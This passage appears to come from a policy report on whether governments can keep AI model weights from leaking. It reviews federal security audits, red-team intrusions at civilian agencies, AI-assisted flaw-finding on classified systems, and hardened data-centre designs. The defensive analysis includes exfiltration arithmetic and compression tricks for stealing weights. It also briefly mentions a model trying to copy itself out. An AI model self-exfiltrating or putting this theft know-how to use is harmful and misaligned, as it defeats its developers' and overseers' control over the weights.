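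Auditors do examine national security systems, but the public sees few of the results. The Defense Department classifies its FISMA ratings. In July 2026 its inspector general announced recommendations from the latest review in DoW OIG's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), which warned that the published results did not fully represent the department's overall rating. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, or DoW.)

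Auditors have published even less about the intelligence agencies. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence* lists 139 recommendations to the director's office between July 2011 and September 2026, of which 57 were still open. They concern management, buildings, staffing and vetting, not network security. One public audit, reported by FedScoop, covered the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office and found risky apps and missing security settings on mobile devices, but this is weak evidence about the security of a classified server room. The audit of the NSA's post-Snowden reforms is still much more useful to an outsider.

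Secrecy can also keep a finding from the people who need to act on it. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding about the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) as top secret and restricted it to 13 people chosen by Secretary Kristi Noem. The TSA had not told the auditors whether it agreed with their findings. A similar restriction on an audit of a server holding model weights could keep the server's administrators from learning about a flaw the auditors had found.

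Congress exempted the intelligence agencies from federal cybersecurity requirements because it expected them to go "above and beyond" what other agencies did, as Sen. Ron Wyden's office put it in 2020. Wyden argued that the CIA's loss of its hacking tools proved the exemption was a mistake. There is a reasonable case for separate rules, since classified networks face different threats and a public list of their flaws would help foreign spies. The intelligence agencies are also still subject to some orders, because President Biden authorised the NSA director in January 2022 to issue binding directives for national security systems.

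Ending the exemption might also achieve less than Wyden hoped, because many civilian agencies don't obey the directives that bind them. In December 2024 CISA ordered them to adopt secure settings for cloud services by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had missed the deadline, and that 78 still did not comply in February 2026. An agency that missed even one mandatory setting counted as failing, but the missing settings included multi-factor login. The inspector general concluded that CISA has no power to enforce its directives.

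### Do bad audits predict breaches?

Poor security reviews are too common across the government to predict which agency will be breached next. OPM's inspector general had warned for years about the weak logins that later let an intruder in. But three years after that breach, a White House report rated roughly three-quarters of agencies' security programmes "at risk" or "at high risk", according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

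The ratings in GAO's 2024 report allow a rough test of whether agencies that fail their reviews are more likely to have a major incident the next year. In the reviews for fiscal year 2021, 18 of the 23 major agencies failed. Three of those 18 had a major incident in fiscal year 2022, and none of the five passing agencies did. That year's three major incidents were breaches of personal data at the Agriculture Department, the Education Department and the Internal Revenue Service, which is part of the Treasury.

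This result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. If the incidents had struck three of the 23 agencies at random, there would have been a 46% chance that all three were failing agencies. The other 15 failing agencies had no major incident that year. They included OPM and the departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the only agencies to score Level 2 on four of the five functions.

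A failing grade also does little to show which agencies are more likely to be breached, because so many fail. In 2021, 18 of 23 agencies failed, so even if every breach happened at a failing agency, a failing agency's chance of a breach would be only about 1.3 times the average. A pass would be much more informative in that case, but passing agencies do get breached. The Justice Department's programme was rated effective in fiscal year 2022, and in February 2023 attackers used ransomware to breach a system at the US Marshals Service, part of the department.

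An agency without a known loss may also have missed one, since detection was the lowest-rated function in the 2022 reviews. In autumn 2014, OPM would have counted as an agency with a bad audit but no known loss of its background files.

One team can be far better or worse than its agency's rating. The State Department scored Level 2 for detection in both 2021 and 2022, but in June 2023 its staff were the first of Storm-0558's victims to notice the intrusion. The safety of a weights file similarly depends on a few machines and administrators, so an audit's specific findings are more useful than the agency's rating. OPM's auditors, for example, had identified the missing login protection before the breach. An auditor who finds that one administrator can copy the weights without anyone else's approval has identified a plausible route for a leak, even if the agency has never had a leak.

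### Paperwork and security

Many people who work with the yearly reviews think the reviews reward paperwork. In GAO's survey, the technology offices of 15 of the 24 largest agencies wanted the measures to focus more on risk and less on compliance. These offices have an interest in criticising reviews of their own work, but nine of the 24 inspectors general agreed with them. Officials at some inspectors general's offices said audits should reflect how well an agency can handle real attacks rather than how well it writes policies.

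One technology office gave the example of an agency with ten systems. Nine consist of a single encrypted server each, and the tenth has 100,000 unencrypted devices full of sensitive data. The agency can report that it encrypts 90% of its systems, although it encrypts fewer than 1% of its devices. A large agency holding model weights could encrypt 99% of its systems and still leave the weights on one of the few exceptions.

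OMB replied that agencies' results would be harder to compare if the measures varied with an agency's size, and that it could not track progress if the measures changed too much each year. GAO accepted much of the criticism. It recommended measures that took account of risk and of the causes of bad security, such as a failure to hold managers responsible. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed with that recommendation.

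The auditors' best defence is that much of what they and the agencies report concerns technical safeguards that make some kinds of theft easier or harder, rather than paperwork. In fiscal year 2022, the 23 agencies reported using multi-factor login on 85% of their systems, whereas OPM had required it for none of its major applications in 2014. Two agencies admitted that they kept no security logs for their critical software. But only 5% of the agencies' 6,218 systems underwent a simulated attack that year, so most of the evidence came from reviews and self-reporting.

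Some recent audits can still be criticized for assessing plans rather than actual protections. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance*, published in November 2026, examined agencies' plans for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device each time, even those already inside it. Almost all of the 22 agencies had plans, but only five had addressed all the guidance GAO selected. An agency with an incomplete plan may still have better protections than one that has not carried out its complete plan.

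### Oversight since 2025

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those at the departments of Defense and Energy. Energy's inspector general audits the weapons laboratories. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law, which requires advance notice to Congress, but did not reinstate anyone.

The offices have continued to publish critical audits. The Small Business Administration's inspector general was among those dismissed, but the office still found that the agency's security was not effective for fiscal year 2025. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether auditors have become more cautious about what they investigate or put in writing. The White House has also proposed shrinking the Homeland Security inspector general's office, according to FedScoop.

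*CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (YAC News, 2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since January 2025 and had lacked a Senate-confirmed director throughout. Lawmakers from both parties have asked whether cuts and vacancies left federal networks more exposed. No official inquiry has linked any of the autumn's breaches to the cuts or vacancies.

Officials told GAO that the gaps in their zero-trust plans were partly due to a lack of staff and money. Bracken (2026), in *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says*, reported on a critical review of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose chief information officer replied that the review ignored "significant improvements". But the weaknesses predate the cuts. In GAO's earlier survey, 21 of 24 inspectors general blamed a lack of accountability among managers,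 and 19 blamed limited resources. CISA also lacked the power to enforce its directives, which more staff would not have changed.

A longer-running tally also suggests a decline. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) tracks 82 recommendations from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel created by Congress. It counted about 35% of them as fully implemented in 2025, down from 48% a year earlier. The share fell because the group no longer counts some earlier reforms as complete; slow progress on new ones would not have lowered it.

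Auditors have also had trouble getting information. *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that GAO was expected to criticise the Department of Homeland Security for being late to tell Congress about several hacks.

The clearest example concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose teams received wide access to agencies' unclassified systems under a January 2025 executive order. For *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026), GAO asked six agencies which systems the teams could access. Four reported access to more than 23 systems but did not give GAO enough information to determine how much the teams could do in them. The other two, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, did not respond to GAO's requests for a list of systems. In an earlier review,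 GAO found that a Treasury bureau had not fully applied its security controls to a DOGE team and that a team member had not properly secured some information.

The order did not cover classified systems, and GAO did not report that the teams had stolen anything. But if one of those unclassified systems had held model weights, GAO could not have determined who had been able to copy them.

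## Government networks attacked on purpose as a test

Auditors often cannot establish who copied what, as GAO found with the DOGE teams. A planned attack avoids this problem because the testers record what they take. The testers, usually called a red team, break into a network with the permission of a few officials and try to do what a spy or criminal would do. Afterwards they compare their notes with what the defenders saw.

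Tests in which red teams attack government networks are the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the evidence about leaks, because a red team knows about every theft it carries out, including those the defenders miss. Inquiries into real breaches cover only thefts that somebody noticed.

### Five months inside a civilian agency

In early 2023 CISA attacked a large civilian agency, which it has not named. The law allows CISA to do this without warning. According to CISA's July 2024 account, the exercise lasted about eight months. For the first five, the testers imitated a hostile state without the knowledge of the agency's security staff. They spent the last three working with the staff to improve the agency's defences.

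The testers took control of one part of the network through a web server that lacked an available patch, but they could not get from there into the main Windows network. They got into the Windows network by sending employees deceptive emails. A former employee had left a file of administrators' passwords in a shared folder, and the passwords for two of the most powerful accounts had not been changed in more than eight years. The testers soon controlled the whole Windows network, including some of the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. They then used the agency's connections with its partners to reach a computer at another federal organisation.

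The security staff did not recognise the intrusion until CISA told them about it in the fifth month. By then the testers had switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods, hoping to attract attention. One afternoon a bug in the testers' software produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. At 8 gigabytes a day, the 500-gigabyte version of a trillion-weight model would take about nine weeks to send.

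The agency had evidence of the attack. Its security software caught several of the testers' programs, including the first one delivered by email, but the staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange traffic, but the security team never heard about it. The testers could see the administrators searching and moved their programs elsewhere. Snowden's and Teixeira's colleagues had also noticed something odd, but the information never reached anyone who would act on it.

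Poor records made the later investigation harder. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so it had presumably lost some from the first weeks by the time CISA told the staff. A real intruder could have made this worse by deleting logs, as Schulte did at the CIA. CISA's testers left the logs alone so that the defenders could learn from them.

The testers promptly told their contacts at the agency that the web server was unpatched, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. Code for exploiting the flaw became public about two weeks after the break-in.

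### Fake records and real passwords at the Interior Department

The Interior Department's inspector general ran a narrower test, which measured only whether the department would notice data leaving. Its report, *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), describes a week of attempts to take personal data from a cloud system that the department considered one of its most important. The testers used invented records that security software would treat as real. They worked on a copy of the system with the same protections, from an account with no special privileges.

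The testers made more than 100 attempts to extract data and got out over a gigabyte, containing more than 30 million fake records. The department's software blocked none of the attempts, and its analysts recognised none of them as malicious. Nobody noticed even the last attempt, in which the testers sent a gigabyte without trying to hide it. The department had never run the regular tests of these controls that federal standards required.

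One protection did work. The testers tried dozens of times to contact internet addresses known to belong to criminals, and the department or CISA blocked every attempt. Like the EINSTEIN system that missed the SolarWinds backdoor, this defence works against known threats, so a capable thief would avoid it by sending the data to a new address.

The test is strong evidence that the department would have missed a small theft from this system, but weaker evidence that it would miss the theft of model weights, because a weights file is hundreds of times larger and might set off an alarm based on volume. However, the inspector general's main recommendation was software that recognises sensitive personal data by its content, which would not recognise weights as secret unless someone had configured it to look for them.

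In an earlier test, published in January 2023, the same office tried to guess the department's passwords. Computers store passwords in scrambled form, and anyone who obtains the scrambled list can test guesses against it for as long as they like. The inspectors took the department's list and, with equipment that cost less than $15,000, worked out the passwords for 18,174 of 85,944 active accounts (21%), including 288 with elevated privileges and 362 belonging to senior officials. The most commonly reused password, "Password-1234", met the department's complexity rules.

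A real attacker would first have had to steal the list. CISA's testers did this at the agency they tested, obtaining the login credentials for the entire Windows network. A password is also less useful when the login requires a second proof of identity, but the inspectors found that 25 of the department's 28 most important systems did not consistently require one. The Department of the Interior OIG made seven recommendations, and two were still open in late 2025.

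In another test, described by CyberScoop, the office's investigators used cheap equipment in public areas to intercept and decode wireless traffic at several of the department's bureaus. An agency could prevent this attack by keeping its most sensitive machines off wireless networks.

### Weapon systems

GAO reported in October 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development between 2012 and 2017. These results may be a better guide to how well the military protects its secrets than those from the Interior Department, which manages parks and public land. Two testers got into one system in one hour and took full control of it in one day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data, a fifth of the size of the compressed trillion-weight model.

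Officials responsible for the weapons told GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. That objection was fair where testers started with more access than an enemy would have. But testers also had only days or weeks, while a hostile state can spend years trying to break into a weapon. The officials also had a poor record of fixing the weaknesses that tests found. When one programme was tested again, it had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in the previous test.

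These results suggest that having more to lose does not by itself make military systems safe. They are weaker evidence about a classified computing centre, because engineers designed many of the weapons before the Pentagon took computer security seriously in its purchasing. A laboratory can choose new equipment for a server that holds model weights.

### Mythos on classified systems

In 2026, US intelligence agencies tested some of their own classified systems with Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricts because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two short descriptions of the results are public, and they differ on the most important point.

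Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing on 11 June that in the tests Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. As Finley reported, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press on 23 June that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

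Finding a flaw is often much easier than using it. Some flaws are of no use to an attacker, and others work only in combination or after the attacker already has an account. Warner may have shortened a more careful briefing, or Rudd may have told him about results the official left out. The official did not say that Mythos failed to exploit the flaws, only that finding them within hours did not imply that it had exploited them. Until somebody publishes more, the safer reading is that the model quickly found real weaknesses in highly sensitive systems, and that how many it could have broken into is unknown.

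The tests are not evidence that an outsider could reach these systems. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as agencies probing their own defences and does not claim that anyone had compromised a real system. An agency testing its own network can give the model whatever connection it needs, but a foreign hacker would first have to cross the air gap.

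The results matter more for the risk from insiders. Software flaws can let an ordinary user of a model gain the powers of the few administrators who can read its weights. In the past, this usually took considerable skill, which neither Teixeira nor most other known leakers seem to have had. A user with help from a capable model would need less skill, but would still have to get that help without attracting attention and then carry the file out. Controls on removable media would therefore become more important.

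### Whether past breach rates still hold

Most recorded breaches happened before attackers had tools like these. If break-ins are now faster and need fewer skilled people, past breach rates will understate the current risk. The real intrusions of autumn 2026, some of which involved AI tools, suggest that this is the case. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a report that the NSA uses Mythos to attack foreign systems. This also suggests that AI makes break-ins easier, because an agency with some of the world's best hackers would have little reason to use the model unless it helped.

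Restricting one model will probably not keep such abilities away from attackers for long. In June, more than 100 security experts wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the danger, because they wanted the government to lift restrictions on tools that many of them would like to use. But many also said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for similar work.

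AI may also change how RAND's attacker grades should be read, because they depend partly on staff and budget. A criminal group (OC3) that uses AI for work that once needed specialists could come closer to a state agency's capability (OC4) without hiring anyone. It would still lack some of what a state has, such as spies who can recruit an administrator.

AI should affect the risk of leaks through intrusion much more than the risk from insiders who carry files out. Schulte and Williams, for example, took files they could already reach, so a better hacking tool would have helped them little. Multiplying the whole historical leak rate by one factor would therefore be a mistake. As an illustration, suppose that past cases suggest a 2% chance of a leak each year, with one percentage point from intrusions and one from insiders. If AI tools triple the intrusion risk and leave the insider risk unchanged,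 the total rises to 4%. If defenders then use the same tools to halve the tripled intrusion risk, the total is 2.5%.

Defenders' one real advantage is that they can test their own systems before an attacker reaches them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had received an earlier version of Mythos in about the second week of June, without clear guidance from the White House. DiMolfetta also reported that a week later the Five Eyes alliance of US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence agencies warned that advanced AI could speed up both attack and defence. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 at about the same time, so even a willing defender may not have the best tool available.

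Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if someone fixes it. The agency CISA tested took more than two weeks to install one available patch, while the FBI has described intruders using AI who gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. Patching also carries risks. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had linked a November outage of a classified network to the patching of PHP, software that runs many websites. After such an outage, an agency may want to test the next patch for longer before installing it.

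Attackers will probably gain most at first, while agencies still have many old flaws to repair. Later, a small, new system that its owners test constantly could become harder to break into than any system in the historical record. Large agencies will find this more difficult. In DiMolfetta (2026), *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, former officials and security experts pointed to old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI as possible ways in. A server for model weights could be new and well tested, but it would still depend on contractors.

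### Tests that start inside, and results that stay secret

A high success rate in these tests does not by itself mean that a leak is likely. The Interior Department's inspectors began their cloud test inside the system, so they measured the chance that a theft would succeed once an intruder was there. To get the annual chance of a theft, that figure must be multiplied by the chance that someone gets in and tries during the year. If that chance were 5% and the department missed every theft, the annual risk from this route would be 5%. CISA's exercise is more informative here because its team started outside.

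The results can also be distorted because testers may choose targets where they expect problems, and dramatic failures are more likely to become public than tests in which defenders caught the team on the first day. The Interior inspectors chose their cloud system for its importance, which reduces the concern about target choice in their case. But a single exercise like CISA's cannot show how often agencies catch such teams. If they caught half, any one team would still have an even chance of going undetected.

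Other limits on the tests make networks look safer than they are. Testers work within agreed rules and do not bribe administrators, threaten their families or wait ten years for a recruit to be promoted. They also avoid damaging systems that an agency needs, which is why the Interior inspectors worked on a copy.

The largest gap in the evidence on whether a government copy of model weights would leak is the lack of published tests on classified networks. Agencies have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret, but they could still publish the design of a test and whether the defenders noticed it. A laboratory could put a dummy file the same size as the weights on the same server, then ask one team with an ordinary user's access and another with an administrator's to get it out of the building.

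## How far lessons from files and hacking tools apply to model weights

Most of the secrets in past breaches were documents, exploits or personnel records. Model weights differ from all three in how easily a thief can take them and how much harm follows, so a risk estimate based on those breaches could be too high or too low.

| | Documents | Exploits | Personnel records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
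| Size | A few kilobytes a page | Usually megabytes | Gigabytes or more for millions of people | Hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes |
| Who needs to read the raw file | Anyone who works on the subject, often thousands of people | Developers and operators, perhaps hundreds | Investigators and clerks, usually one record at a time | A few administrators, unless the agency trains the model further |
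| Must it sit on running machines? | No, though agencies usually keep it online | Only during development and use | Yes, if staff need to search it | Yes, whenever the model is in use |
| Can a thief use it at once? | Yes, after reading it | Yes, against unpatched computers | Yes, but finding useful people takes work | Yes, with a server of high-end chips |
| Can the custodian repair the loss? | Partly, by changing plans | Largely, once users install a patch | Hardly at all | No |
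| How fast does it lose value? | Over days or decades | Suddenly, after a patch | Over a career | Probably within about a year |

The number of people who can read a file matters most for theft by insiders. Teixeira could open intelligence reports because agencies had built the network to share them, but very few people need to open a weights file. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI developers would not require direct read access to the full model's weights. Most work at an agency that only asks a model questions would not require it either. An estimate of insider risk should therefore multiply the leak rate per person by the number of people who can copy the file, not by the number who use the model.

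Carelessness can increase that number. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said AI developers' weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Weights are harder to keep offline than a finished exploit, because they have to be on a working computer whenever the model is in use. OPM's background files are the closest match, since staff had to be able to search them and an intruder could reach them with a contractor's login. Unlike OPM's staff, who needed to see the records themselves, a model's users need only its answers.

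The loss of weights is also harder to repair, because no patch can stop a stolen model from working. Weights are in this respect more like the fingerprints stolen from OPM, except that fingerprints stay useful for a lifetime.

### How long it takes to send the file

Sending two terabytes over a link of 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, takes about 44 hours. Over a link capped at 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days. The thief also needs nearly all of the weights, because a tenth of them is not enough to run the model, whereas Teixeira did serious damage with a few hundred documents.

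Six months is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, but OPM's second intruder went unnoticed for more than eleven. Intruders have also stolen large amounts of data over a network. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter, although the most sensitive files were on computers with no internet connection. Most other network thefts and tests of known size were much smaller. For example, Pentagon testers copied 100 gigabytes from a weapon system.

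A thief may be able to compress the two terabytes before sending them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller. At 16 times smaller, the six-month transfer would take less than 12 days. Companies compress models much less because they need a file that runs well immediately, while a thief can spend time and money restoring it afterwards.

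The evidence for these ratios is uneven. Brown and colleagues tested performance after compression only on small models. A model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed about 14-fold, scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before. A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% after roughly 10-fold compression on a test where guessing gets 25%, though the researchers also did much less to restore its performance. The highest ratios come from a 70-billion-weight model. Its weights survived compression well by a mathematical measure, but the researchers did not fully test whether the model still worked. A 16-fold reduction therefore seems plausible for a leading model, while 100-fold is speculative. If an agency already stores its model at half a byte per weight, part of that reduction is already done, since 500 gigabytes is only four times the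 size of the 16-fold version.

The thief's advantage from a shorter transfer depends on how likely the custodian is to notice the theft. If the custodian has a constant chance *p* of noticing each day, a transfer that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

| Chance of noticing each day | Success over 185 days | Success over 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the figure Brown and colleagues assume) | 83% | 99% |
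| 1% | 16% | 89% |

Even a six-month transfer would usually work against an agency that notices almost nothing. Compression matters more against a fairly good defender, who would probably catch a six-month transfer but miss one that took 12 days.

A limit on the network link does not slow copying to a portable drive, which can take the full two terabytes in 33 minutes if it writes a gigabyte per second. Brown and colleagues leave insiders with USB drives out of their calculations. But Martin's 50 terabytes and Schulte's archive of probably about one terabyte both left top-secret workplaces without crossing the internet, and Williams and Arshad used portable devices too. The size of the file is therefore a weak defence at an air-gapped site unless the agency also controls drives.

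### Protections that suit a large file

Model weights are far larger than the answers users need, so limiting how much data leaves the network could help protect them. Such a limit would not protect ordinary intelligence reports, because a single page can be damaging. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it holds even when nobody notices the attempted theft.

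An agency can set a very low limit if users only need text. To keep the transfer time at six months for a file 16 times smaller, it would have to lower the limit from 1 megabit per second to about 62 kilobits per second. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The slower link could carry that much for more than 20,000 people if they spread their use evenly over the day, but it could not carry half an hour of video a day for even one person. AI agents that write and test software can also produce far more output than anyone reads, so an agency might have to run them inside the protected area and send out only the results.

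A cap works best with an interface that accepts questions and returns answers but has no command for reading the weights file. Nevo warned AI Frontiers that such interfaces are not a reliable barrier when anyone on the internet can reach them, because an attacker may extract sensitive information through them. Attackers can also use a model's answers to train an imitation. Both dangers are smaller on a closed network with a few thousand vetted users, although one of those users could still be secretly working for an outsider.

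Some sites also use data diodes, devices that physically restrict data to one direction. A diode pointing into the machine room lets questions in but nothing out. Answers have to leave over a separate link, so the cap on outgoing data is still necessary. The diode does make an attack harder, because an intruder cannot use the same link to send commands and see their results.

Two-person control guards against an administrator with a portable drive. One version requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, for example by giving each half of a key. This would have stopped Schulte from working alone after his colleagues left the office. But it depends on people following it every day, and auditors found that the NSA was still not applying its own two-person rule properly five years after Snowden's leak.

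Confidential computing reduces how much an agency has to trust its administrators. The weights stay encrypted on disk and on the way to the chip. The hardware must prove that it is running approved software before it receives the key, and it then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. The AI chipmaker NVIDIA describes a version for customers who run a model on their own premises, in which the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. Los Alamos could in principle hold o3 this way, so that its own administrators could not read the weights, but whether it does is not public.

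Current chips do not fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and that manufacturers do not claim to withstand physical attacks. An attacker inside a laboratory would have physical access. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The ranking suggests that the experts regarded both as unfinished, though some of the people behind the survey work for companies that sell AI security.

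If these protections fail, a hidden mark in the weights may at least show where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues embedded a code that could record the time and place of storage, and could still read it after ordinary further training. They did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. A developer could give each government copy its own mark and use it to trace a leaked file to the custodian that lost it. This would not help if a foreign state stole a copy and never released it.

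### RAND's data centre and the SL5 draft

Two designs published in 2026 combine these protections and aim for SL5, the grade meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building that runs finished models but does not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by one-way links, uses mathematical proof to check the most important components, and leaves out any feature the site does not need. According to the report, an organisation could build such a building today with proven technology.

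The building would be inconvenient to use because it would have few connections to the outside, its software would be fixed, and hardly anyone could go in. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. An intelligence agency that wants answers to secret questions could probably work within these limits, but they would rule out a model that searches the web or changes every few weeks.

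The SL5 draft covers training as well as use. Thiergart and Tzfati belong to a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Their design puts the weights in "enclaves" inside an air-gapped network. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so engineers cannot experiment directly on the machines that hold the weights. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure rooms at all times, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

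These rules would be burdensome for a developer. Each enclave has to fit within one site, and anything too large for the capped link must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. Using drives for large transfers also brings portable storage back into the building, although a thief would need the encryption key as well as the drive.

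The draft explicitly leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. It counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but has no specific measures against one yet. Its target date for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, partly because new security features in chips take years to develop.

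### Would a purpose-built government site be safer?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo argued that no existing facility or security plan could "both fully utilize and defend" the most advanced AI systems against top-priority operations by the most capable states. He proposed that the Defense or Energy Department lead an effort to build such a facility. It would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own it but run it with private partners, much as it runs the national laboratories. Small pilot sites that only run models would come first. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, sometimes starting with an insider's login.

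There are good reasons to think such a site would do better than past custodians. OPM had to protect decades-old systems, and the CIA had to let about a hundred developers on its DevLAN network work freely on the tools that one of them stole. A new site would hold a few files for one purpose, so its designers could leave out most of the software, people and connections that let thieves in elsewhere. A government can also investigate employees' backgrounds in depth, use encryption equipment that the NSA reserves for government work, and warn the site about particular foreign spies, none of which a company can easily do.

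But DevLAN also had an air gap, armed guards and official accreditation. It failed because the people who ran it wanted the tools to be easy to use and nobody was responsible for the whole system's security. A purpose-built site would face similar pressure, because its users would see better models appear every few months and ask for exceptions to the fixed software. Each exception would make the site more like an ordinary one. Running it like a national laboratory could also reproduce the confusion over responsibility that Baker and Hamilton found at Los Alamos. Keeping several developers' models in one building would give foreign intelligence services more reason to spend years trying to get in.

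The argument is most convincing for a small site that only runs models, because strict rules interfere least with that work. It barely applies to the copies governments hold now. Venado is a general scientific supercomputer that researchers from three laboratories share, which is almost the opposite of RAND's design.

Nevo's statement still appears to be true in December 2026. RAND now claims that proven technology is enough for a site that runs models, which is a real change, but in August it was still urging organisations to begin detailed design and prototypes. RAND also accepts heavy restrictions on the site, so the building would protect a model but not allow its full use. Government guidance is at an early stage too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was a first public draft in July. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S.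 AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still argued that Washington should treat the developers' security as a national responsibility. A secret facility could exist, but nothing public suggests that one does.

### How long a stolen copy stays important

A stolen nuclear weapon design can be useful for decades, but a stolen model loses value as other models catch up. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) gave the example of a model from OpenAI's o3 series, the same series as the weights at Los Alamos. In January 2025, that model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18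 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

A criminal who stole a model to sell access to it would therefore soon struggle to find customers. Price matters less to a thief who cannot buy the model legally, or who wants it without the developer's safeguards. That thief's alternative to stealing is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones range from about four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its general ability index. For hacking skills, which matter more to a spy service, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months.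 *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen.

OpenAI's o3, the model at Los Alamos, fits this range. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored about the same as o3 on Epoch AI's index. This was nine months after o3's release and about eight months after OpenAI staff reportedly carried its weights to the laboratory.

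So a theft does most of its harm in the first year, and custodians often take about that long or longer to notice one. The CIA took 321 days to discover Schulte's theft, and Trenchant took about two and a half years to discover Williams's. By the time an agency discovered that its weights had been stolen, anyone might be able to download an equally good model. Better detection would therefore help less than it does with personnel records, which put the people they describe at risk for years. An agency could reduce the harm by deleting old copies and waiting six months before installing a new model, but by waiting it would lose the advantage that made it want the model.

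Some copies would stay valuable for longer. If an agency trains a model on classified data, no public model will learn the same things, and the stolen weights might reveal parts of the data. A developer's unreleased model could also be further ahead of open models than these lags suggest. Thiergart and colleagues are most concerned about models that can do AI research by themselves. A state that stole one could use it for a few months to improve its own models, and would keep those improvements after the stolen copy was out of date.

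Models go out of date quickly, which also gives a thief a reason to keep their access after the first theft. If an agency updated its model twice a year, an intruder or a recruited administrator who still had access could copy each new version as it arrived.

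## How often governments lose secrets: leak rates and the cases that are missing

The thefts from the NSA, the CIA and Los Alamos show that governments sometimes lose closely guarded files, but not how often. These cases are famous because the secrets got out. Calculating a leak rate also requires knowing how many similar secrets governments held in the same years, and for how long, and most of that information is classified.

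The leak rate depends heavily on how many secrets were held in total, and that number is missing. Suppose three collections of hacking tools leaked over ten years. If governments and their contractors kept only three such collections, each had about a 10% chance of leaking in a given year. If they kept 30, the chance was about 1%. Public information about the three leaks would not show which figure was right.

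One way around the problem is to count people instead of secrets. The US government publishes some figures on how many people hold clearances, and court records show how many it has caught leaking secrets.

### Spies per million cleared people
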